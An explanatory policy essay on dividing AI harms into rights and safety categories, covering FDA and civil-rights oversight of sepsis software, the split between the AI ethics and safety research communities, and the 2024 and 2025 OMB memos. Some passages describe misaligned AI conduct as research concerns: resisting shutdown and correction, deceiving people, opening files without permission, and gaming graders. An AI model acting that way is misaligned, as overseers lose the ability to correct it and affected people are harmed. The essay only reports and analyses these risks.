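# Separate rights and safety categories in AI oversight

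## Rights harms, safety harms and what an oversight category does

Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) often divide the harm it can do into harms to rights and harms to safety. Rights harms include discrimination, unlawful surveillance and unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. Safety harms range from a single injury to a catastrophe. The division affects which agency handles a problem, whom that agency hires and what a developer has to test. US federal agencies used these two labels in 2024, until the White House budget office merged them a year later. Other governments divide the harms differently, and many AI systems fall into both categories.

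### One hospital model, two officials

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its symptoms, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other conditions, and each hour of delayed treatment can cut survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Some hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients continuously and flags those who may be developing sepsis.

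The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one claim to oversee such software because it regulates medical devices in the United States. In a letter of April 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device as a Class II device, the middle of three risk classes. The review took almost fourteen months, according to the dates in the FDA's public database record, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

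The Office for Civil Rights, also part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has a claim to oversight too. It enforces Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programs. The regulation, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal rules), prohibits hospitals from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", which include sepsis alarms.

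A hypothetical example shows how both officials could be right. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis in a year, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and nurses working alone spot 70% of the cases in each group in time. The hospital then installs a model trained mostly on data from majority patients, and the nurses come to rely on it. They now catch 90% of majority cases and 50% of minority cases. Total missed cases fall from 300 to 140, which a safety official would call a large success. But missed cases among minority patients rise from 30 to 50, and a civil-rights official would want to know why. Conversely, a model that spots only 40% of cases in both groups treats them equally but is dangerous.

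A rights harm is damage to a legally protected interest, such as equal treatment, privacy, free speech, fair process or access to public services. A safety harm is damage to life, health, property, infrastructure or the environment, on any scale from a single injury to a catastrophe. The twenty extra minority patients in the example suffer both kinds of harm.

Real cases are just as hard to classify. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles for automated systems, lists a sepsis model as an example of a safety failure. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model, and an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. The same document lists health algorithms that discount the severity of disease in Black Americans under discrimination. Both are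 clinical prediction tools, and the entries differ in which failure had been measured. The White House post that announced the document, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), mentioned Black Americans who could not get a kidney transplant because an AI system treated them as being at lower risk of kidney disease, which is discrimination and can also be fatal.

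### Two meanings of safety

"Safety" has two meanings in these debates, and confusing them causes much of the trouble. Product safety, the older meaning, requires that a product not injure people when they use it as intended or in ways its maker could foresee. The sepsis clearance and standards for cars both fall under product safety. Frontier safety means preventing catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

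Product safety and frontier AI safety call for different evidence. A device reviewer knows what the product is for, can compare it with similar products and can count injuries after it goes on sale. A frontier safety researcher studies a model with no single purpose and asks what it could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. The worst outcomes have never happened, so they have no accident rate.

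Passing one kind of check is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the other. A model that refuses every request about pathogens may still give a nurse the wrong dose. If a minister promises a law on "AI safety", a manufacturer of infusion pumps and a researcher on advanced AI will expect quite different laws.

### Where the two traditions came from

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, date the rights tradition's turning point to 2014. Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so this is partly a participant's account. In February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data, a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP published its Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. The coalition called for an end to high-tech profiling and closer scrutiny of computerized decisions about work, health, education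 and credit. It also asked for more personal control over data and protection from harm caused by inaccurate data (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time*, 2014).

Researchers took up the same concerns. Later in 2014, computer scientists, lawyers and policy specialists, including some of the people behind the civil-rights principles, held the first meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed racial bias in the mistakes of a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. By 2018 the academic meeting had grown into a conference with more than 450 attendees. Companies and governments issued dozens of statements of principle. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 analysis of 84 of these statements, more than half of which shared the same few ideas, including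 fairness and privacy.

The Blueprint of October 2022 grouped this work into five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems. The Blueprint was not binding and stated that it was not US government policy, but a 2023 presidential order required the budget office to draw on it when writing binding rules for agencies.

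Despite its title, the document covers safety as well as rights. Safety is the first of its principles and also appears in a list of critical services to which people should have equal access. The safety section also describes a moderation system that silenced Black users for quoting racist messages in order to criticize them, and software that repeatedly sent police to the same neighborhoods. Many lawyers would classify both as rights issues. The rights tradition therefore already included product safety as something people are entitled to. None of the five principles deals with catastrophe from advanced models.

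The safety tradition started with engineering and product law. The standard wording in the FDA's sepsis letter still refers to devices on sale before May 28, 1976, the day the Medical Device Amendments became law. The Blueprint's drafters took their model of good safety regulation from cars, where a national agency sets standards and evaluates vehicles, and local authorities make drivers slow down near schools.

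Research on advanced AI joined this tradition late and from outside. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the field as mainly concerned with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. Its best-known books are Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, from 2019. The argument starts from the premise that people can build, perhaps soon, machines far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain power. Its other premises are that intelligent machines will not necessarily have good aims, and that almost any aim gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The conclusion is that unless developers get the aims right, they may create something that works against people and resists correction.

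Häggström, who sympathizes with this side, grants that the argument is not a mathematical theorem. Two open letters brought the argument to a wide audience in the spring of 2023, and researchers have since begun to study the divide between the people who make it and those who work on fairness.

### What a category decides

An oversight category gives some body the legal power to act. The FDA's power over software depends on the definition of "device", and the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 act of Congress removed some decision-support software from that definition. According to the National Law Review's summary of the guidance, software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. The summary also indicates that oversight is likely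 for software that interprets signals or images, issues time-critical directives or does not show its logic. The CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the alarms that the FDA treats as devices.

MedCity News (2026) reported that many sepsis tools operated without any FDA review because hospitals deployed them as general decision support. A missed case of sepsis was just as deadly whether or not the FDA had reviewed the tool.

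The civil-rights office set a different boundary. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, its definition covers any tool, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions, but excludes tools for things like patient scheduling and staffing. A paper scoring chart therefore counts. Dividing work between offices can also leave a harm that no office takes responsibility for. Friedler and Selbst suggest that privacy was not a focus of the 2024 federal memo on AI partly because one branch of the budget office handled privacy and another led the memo.

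An agency's jurisdiction shapes whom it hires. An agency that clears devices needs engineers, clinicians and statisticians, while one that investigates discrimination needs lawyers and people who can take complaints. Hospital staffing follows the same pattern. The civil-rights regulation requires hospitals to have a coordinator who processes grievances, oversees interpreting and disability access, and arranges staff training. None of these duties requires the ability to check a model's error rates, so a complaint about a biased alarm may go to someone who has no means of testing it.

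The category also determines how a system is assessed. Rights rules tend to call for an impact assessment, which documents, before a system is used, whom it may affect, how, and what will be done about it. They may also call for a bias test, which measures whether errors or outcomes differ between groups. Frontier safety relies on the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, even if no one uses it that way.

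The sepsis device's founder told MedCity News that the work with the FDA covered missed cases, alert fatigue (when staff tune out an alarm that goes off too often), and performance across different hospitals and patient populations. The last of these is close to a bias test, although it came out of a safety review.

On the civil-rights side, hospitals need only make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights does not prescribe the steps. A hospital has to examine software that takes a patient's age as an input. If the software uses no protected trait but still misses more Black patients, the general ban on discrimination applies, but the specific duty to identify such tools does not.

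### A person's complaint and a population's risk

The underlying difference between rights and risks is their legal form. A right belongs to a person, who can complain that someone has violated it and seek a remedy. Because a risk is not tied to anyone in particular, officials estimate how likely a harm is across a population and how bad it would be, then reduce the risk to a level they are willing to accept.

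A patient who thinks a hospital's software discriminated against her can file a grievance with the hospital, which must keep the record for at least three years. She can also complain to the Office for Civil Rights, whose enforcement powers include cutting off federal funding. She does not have to show that the model performs badly on average.

Under risk regulation, somebody has to choose what level of risk is acceptable. The Blueprint's drafters proposed existing human performance as the minimum. The invented hospital model easily exceeds that minimum overall, catching 86% of cases against 70% before, but falls short of it for the minority. A voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, leaves the level to each organization. Friedler and Selbst observe that an organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow that framework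 and do little or nothing.

Individual rights also have a weakness here, because a patient whose alarm never sounded doesn't know that it should have. Even if she finds out, a single missed case looks like bad luck, and a pattern appears only in the rates for many patients. The Blueprint says that US law has long protected individuals but has sometimes struggled when the effects show most clearly in a whole community, and it calls for redress at both levels.

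US health policy has since moved toward a focus on individuals. On July 23, 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under that rule, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one racial group more than others, even if no one intended to discriminate. Investigators may still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent. "Civil rights laws protect Americans as individuals," said Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil-rights office.

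Nobody in the invented hospital intended to discriminate, so the rise from 30 missed cases to 50 would no longer be enough by itself to establish a violation of Title VI. The regulation on decision tools survives. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a court struck down only the gender identity provisions of the wider health rule. But that rule takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations, and it is unclear how much an unintended disparity still counts under it. The FDA's safety review may now be the better place to catch unequal error rates, provided the reviewers ask for figures by group.

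### Three risks that fit badly

Manipulation is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgment. A person talked into a bad decision by a chatbot may have neither an injury to show a safety agency nor a violated right to name in a complaint. Häggström treats manipulation as a frontier AI danger, because an AI without a robot body could still get things done by deceiving people.

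Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its developers or users do not intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It can violate people's rights as well as threaten their safety. For example, a system that opened files it had no permission to read may have violated the privacy of thousands of people without injuring anyone.

Concentration of power occurs when a few people, companies or state bodies use AI to gain power that others can no longer check. Each step toward it can be lawful and physically harmless. Testing the model won't reveal the danger, because it depends on who controls the model and who can refuse them.

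## How far apart the ethics and safety research communities are

Two main communities study harm from AI. AI ethics, which grew out of civil-rights and fairness work, concentrates on rights harms, and AI safety concentrates on frontier safety. If the two rarely work together, agencies that rely on their advice could end up divided in the same way. Two pairs of researchers have tried to measure how far apart the communities are, and both of their headline numbers need careful interpretation.

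### Subjects, methods and evidence

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. An ethics researcher might compare rejection rates by race and sex, interview rejected applicants and ask whether anyone could appeal. A safety researcher would be more likely to test whether the model had learned to get high ratings from its graders instead of picking good candidates, or whether its written reasoning was related to its choice.

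Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found roughly this split when they compared the wording and subjects of 3,555 papers. Injustice, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers. Catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors and collusion between AI systems came up mostly in safety papers. Methods differed too. Ethics researchers involve affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers trace the computations inside a model, which is still rare in ethics.

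Ethics researchers mostly look for harm that has already reached someone, for example by auditing a system in use. Safety researchers try to anticipate harm by deliberately attacking a model to find its failures (red-teaming) or by building tests that would reveal a dangerous tendency. An ethics researcher can object that a contrived test has hurt nobody, and a safety researcher can answer that research on catastrophes shouldn't wait until there are victims.

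According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), the communities also explain failure differently. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions and history behind the system. If the screening model rejects too many women, a safety researcher may want to correct the training target. An ethics researcher may ask why the company's past hires were mostly men, and who decided to treat those hires as the standard.

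### Complaints in both directions

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the criticisms each side makes of the other. Critics from the ethics community say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. They also describe the safety community as a narrow, well-educated and mostly white male group that overlooks harms to minorities because its members are unlikely to suffer them. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with ridicule instead of argument. Some compare working on bias alone to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Roytburg and Miller report a further complaint from engineers, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to guide how a model is trained.

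Häggström, writing from the safety side, expected to find the two camps equally keen to silence each other, but concluded that calls for the other side to leave the limelight come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. However, Bristow and colleagues record some safety researchers dismissing discrimination as a "pet issue".

Much of the disagreement between the two communities is about how AI will develop. Bristow and colleagues identify the chance of out-of-control AI as one of the root disagreements: safety researchers generally expect continued progress to make such systems possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates between experts, likewise finds that disputes about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) concern what AI will do rather than which outcomes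 would be good. One such dispute, which evidence could in principle settle, is whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace.

Differences in values also matter. Two people who agree on a 1% chance of catastrophe can still disagree about what to fund if one gives future generations equal weight and the other gives priority to people who are badly off now. Many people fit neither camp. In a text reposted by OODA Loop, Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype, calls any talk of a "schism" between the two camps ahistorical.

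### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The most persistent charge against the safety community is that its warnings crowd out other concerns. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to. Mills (2026) reported a similar complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

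The computer scientist Timnit Gebru goes further, arguing in an October 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, that technology executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing law. Her claim is about who benefits, so it could be true even if nobody's attention shifted. Bristow and colleagues accept much of it. Extinction talk makes a company's product sound powerful and can steer regulators toward hypothetical machines and away from copyright or surveillance, but these effects don't show whether the risk is real.

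The claim about attention assumes a fixed supply. Häggström points out that the supply could grow, because alarm about advanced AI might interest people in AI's effects generally, and some of that interest would spill over to ethics. He cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald found that after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, attention and resources for AI ethics rose during the rest of the year. Public interest in AI was surging anyway, so this is weak evidence that the coverage caused the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to tackling ethics problems.

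The best test so far is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

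The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

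In the second experiment, however, the doomsday headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

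These experiments are good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also cast doubt on it by arguing that extinction messages have failed to mobilize people in any lasting way, while messages about jobs and mental health raise concern. But Hoes and Gilardi did not study foundations or legislatures, where critics of the safety community say the damage occurs. Foundations have fixed budgets and legislatures have limited time for hearings, so they must choose between issues in a way that survey respondents do not.

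### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation through co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author in the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers.

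People quote the finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. The same paper reports that 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) are mixed. The network leaves out anyone with only one paper. If half of these authors publish in both communities, it is hard to see how 83.1% of collaborations could stay within one.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties are to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are to other ethics authors. So for every 100 ties between the communities, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. This means 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, are internal. The total includes no mixed category, so every tie that Roytburg and Miller counted has an author labeled safety or ethics at each end.

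If Roytburg and Miller had dropped the mixed authors, 100% of the remaining collaborations would have been within one side. A pure safety author has, by definition, written only pure safety papers, so each of her co-authors has a safety paper too and cannot be pure ethics. If Roytburg and Miller applied their definitions as written, they must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, by a rule they do not describe.

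The 83.1% therefore seems to mean that co-authors lean the same way about five times in six. Roytburg and Miller write that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which the figure does not show. Random pairing would give about half, so the tendency is large, but some of it comes from the method. A joint paper adds the same keywords to each of its authors' scores, which pushes co-authors toward the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling labels at random among authors, but this check cannot measure how much of the figure comes from the shared keywords.

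The 51% figure is also uncertain because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation". A fairness paper that used either word could cause all its authors to be classified as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges between the communities is weaker. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections, but the table behind this claim counts authors, not papers. It shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Prolific authors connect researchers throughout the network, and hardly more so between ethics and safety than elsewhere.

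Distances between the two communities are also smaller than the word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to the safety community than to one another.

### Who discusses whom

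Because researchers can read and answer each other's work without writing together, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it deals with the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high or low engagement and high or low integration.

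| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: attacks the other field's framing | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement: leaves the other field's positions aside | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: sets both fields' concerns side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: works through disagreements and looks for shared problems | High | High | 59 |

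Of the papers whose full text could be obtained, 95.4% showed disengagement. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression, although the comparison rests on only 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 safety ones.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures overstate how well independent readers would agree with the model.

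Uncertain scoring could easily double or halve the number of bridging papers without changing the main result. The bigger problem is the word "disengagement". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring applies it to any paper that doesn't discuss the other field's positions. Someone who writes about how to detect a hidden backdoor in a model has no particular reason to discuss hiring bias, and isn't refusing to engage by leaving it out. Without the same figure for another pair of neighboring fields, nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

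Their map of shared problems may be more useful. Both communities work on explaining what a model does, on benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, on disclosure about training data, and on systems that break down when conditions change. Both also study how to learn what people value and get a system to respect it. But they often want to learn different things about the same problem. When conditions change, safety researchers worry about a drop in performance, while ethics researchers ask which groups of people the errors fall on.

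### Separate or joint research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor joint work on particular problems but do not want to merge the communities. Two groups with different assumptions can follow independent lines of inquiry, and forcing them together might dilute both. Even hostile criticism can help by exposing whose evidence counts and who decided that. A merged field would also need common priorities, and its better-funded members might well set them.

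The case for joint work is strongest where one community's fix causes a harm that the other works to prevent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a model against marginalized groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust to attack is harder than doing either alone. They propose systematic studies of how such safeguards interact. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to break its safeguards and treating groups fairly.

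None of the 59 papers that bridge ethics and safety dealt with robustness to attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with the other community. Researchers who work across the two communities tend to discuss values and governance and leave the engineering, where the safeguards conflict, to specialists.

Other proposals in the two papers include joint doctoral programs, conference tracks with mixed reviewers, a shared account of what an evaluation can prove, and research on failures that arise when many AI systems interact. The shared account looks the most valuable for regulators, who have to decide what a developer may do after its system passes a test.

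### From research communities to agencies

There is little evidence that the research divide caused the division between agencies. The abstract of the 2025 version of Roytburg and Miller's paper said that policy frameworks "increasingly mirror" the split between the communities. They supported this with two documents, neither of which set up an agency. They describe the International AI Safety Report as largely neglecting bias and fairness, and they say UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not engage with catastrophe. They removed the sentence from the abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

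Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also assert that the tensions shape how governments rank risks, but they did not study funding or institutions. Neither pair tracked researchers who took government jobs or traced a regulator's duties to one community's papers.

The timing counts against the idea that either research community influenced older agencies, since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 came decades before either community formed. One community's influence is more plausible in bodies that governments have recently created to study frontier models, because their founders inherited no long-established staff or procedures.

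## How US federal agencies used two categories in 2024 and one in 2025

In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, told them to label their riskier uses of AI as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced the two labels with one. Both systems covered the same agencies, and often the same software, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

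The rules cover only the AI that agencies themselves use. Friedler and Selbst give the examples of software that detects invasive bullfrogs and models that estimate veterans' risk of suicide. The rules do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the required practices.

### Two definitions that overlapped

OMB set out the two categories in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo usually called M-24-10. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked for minimum practices wherever government AI affected "people's rights or safety", and OMB defined each category.

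AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that concerned a specific person or organization and had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on at least one of three groups of interests. These were civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as housing, credit and jobs; and access to critical government services. Friedler and Selbst trace the three groups, almost word for word, to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

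AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information. OMB interpreted safety broadly to include mental health, harassment and voting systems.

The definitions followed the legal difference between a right and a risk. A decision counted as rights-impacting only if it concerned and affected a particular person, while a system counted as safety-impacting if it could cause harm, including to something other than a person, such as a river.

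Because applying the definitions takes judgment, OMB added two lists of purposes that agencies had to presume were covered. The safety list included dams, power grids, nuclear reactors, self-driving vehicles, industrial emissions and elections. The rights list included removing protected speech, identifying criminal suspects, assessing immigrants, detecting emotions, disciplining students, screening tenants, hiring, and deciding child custody.

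One item appeared in identical words in both lists, covering medical devices, diagnosis, health insurance, suicide risk and the flagging of patients for intervention. A sepsis alarm in a veterans' hospital would therefore have been presumed both rights-impacting and safety-impacting. Only the agency's chief AI officer, a post that OMB required every agency to fill, could overturn a presumption. The officer had to assess the risks of that specific system in writing and report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

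### Nine practices for both categories, six more for rights

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for each system in either category, or stop using it. Nine practices applied to both categories.

Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit, the people it would affect most, the ways it could fail and the quality of its data. The agency also had to test the system in conditions close to real use. Someone outside the development team then had to review the assessment and the test results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

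Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year with fresh tests, and reduce any new risks it found. It had to train staff, including on automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The agency had to decide which of the system's actions required a person's involvement, and provide a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough. It also had to publish a plain-language description of the system and tell people who dealt with it that AI was involved.

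Rights-impacting AI came with six further practices. Suppose a benefits agency used a model to flag claims as fraudulent:

- **Equity assessment.** The agency had to check whether its data included protected traits such as race, and whether other facts could stand in for them. It had to measure whether the model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the model for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.
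- **Consultation.** The agency had to seek the views of affected communities. For fraud detection it did not have to consult the people under investigation, but OMB suggested a representative group instead.
- **Discrimination monitoring.** Checks for discrimination had to continue after launch, because a change in the claims or the software could create a disparity that the first test had missed.
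- **Notice.** If the model led to a denial, the agency had to tell the claimant, provide a contact and, where one existed, explain the right to appeal.
- **Human review.** A claimant who contested the result had to be able to reach a person who could reconsider it, where this was practicable.
- **Opt-out.** People had to be able to choose a human alternative to the AI. This claimant could not, because OMB exempted systems used only to detect fraud.

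OMB required no extra practices specifically for safety-impacting AI. It did not, for example, require agencies to report accidents or to test what an attacker could do with a system. If an agency had already labeled a system rights-impacting, adding the safety label would not have changed the agency's duties.

Within agencies, the two categories determined how much work a system required, but not which office did it. Each agency's chief AI officer was responsible for both categories and was supposed to work with the agency's privacy and civil-rights officials to identify the systems in each.

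### One category and seven practices

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

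The 2025 memo has a single category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six things. Three concern rights and access to services, and the other three are human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets.

OMB took this wording from the old rights definition, applied it to safety too, and dropped the safety definition's reference to "potential" harm. The new definition makes sense for safety only if "effect" includes possible effects, because a dam controller that has never failed has not yet hurt anyone. OMB apparently intended that reading, since it describes high-impact AI elsewhere in the memo as AI that "could have significant impacts".

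M-25-21 requires seven practices for every high-impact use. Some combine several of the old ones:

| Practice | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both categories | Kept |
| Testing before use | Both categories | Kept |
| Independent review | Both categories | Kept, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring and human review | Both categories, with a review at least yearly | Kept, with "periodic" review |
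| Staff training | Both categories | Kept |
| Human oversight and fail-safes | Both categories | Kept |
| Plain-language public notice | Both categories | Dropped as a practice; public inventory remains |
| Measuring disparities between groups | Rights only | Dropped as a specific duty |
| Consulting affected communities | Rights only | Replaced by a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
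| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights only | Folded into general monitoring for violations of law |
| Notice to people harmed | Rights only | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Rights only | Kept and extended to all high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Rights only | Dropped, except in some pilots |

A new exemption lets an agency try out a system without the minimum practices if the trial is small and short and the chief AI officer approves it. The agency must let people opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. A member of the public could therefore have notice and an opt-out during a trial and lose both when the agency adopts the system permanently.

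OMB also shortened the list of presumed uses. It removed elections, most uses in education, industrial emissions, emotion detection, tenant screening, child custody and the copying of someone's voice without consent. Some of these uses can still qualify under the general definition, which mentions education and housing. But an official whose software detects cheating in a federally run school now has to decide whether it meets that definition, because the list no longer covers it.

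M-24-10 already directed agencies to weigh benefits against risks in the impact assessment, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes a change from a precautionary approach that put rights first to a trade-off between benefits and risks. The 2025 version leaves out the instruction not to use AI whose benefits do not outweigh its risks, and requires a signature from the official who accepts the risk. The grounds for a waiver are almost word for word the same in the two memos, although Langevin describes the new waiver rules as more permissive. Both memos let a chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

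### The "principal basis" test

Critics of the 2025 memo have focused on the words "principal basis". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts the Biden administration's rule for AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome with the Trump administration's rule for AI that is "the principal basis" for it. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the analysis, called the new test "extremely narrow" in an interview for FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

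The phrase "principal basis" already appeared in both 2024 definitions, and M-24-10 told agencies to apply it when they assessed a system. Langevin correctly describes it as common to the 2024 and 2025 memos. Friedler and Selbst note that M-24-10 used it where the Blueprint had covered any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people.

In 2024, agencies had to presume that AI was rights-impacting or safety-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of a listed activity. In 2025, OMB had agencies presume that a listed use was high-impact only if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action. An official must now decide whether the AI meets that test, which is the hardest part of the definition, before the list applies. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed area without being high-impact, because its output may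 not be a principal basis for the decision.

Suppose an FBI field office receives 1,000 tips about threats and a model ranks them. Agents have time to read the top 100, and they decide which of those to pursue. Under the 2024 list, the office would have had to presume the model was rights-impacting, because its ranking significantly influences whom the FBI investigates. Under the 2025 wording, the office could argue that agents make the decisions and the model only sets the order. But the ranking would be the only basis for taking no action on the 900 tips that nobody reads.

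M-25-21 gives some support to the stricter view of that example. OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Both memos also use the phrase "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have more than one. Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis". If agencies read it that way too, they are applying a narrower rule than OMB wrote.

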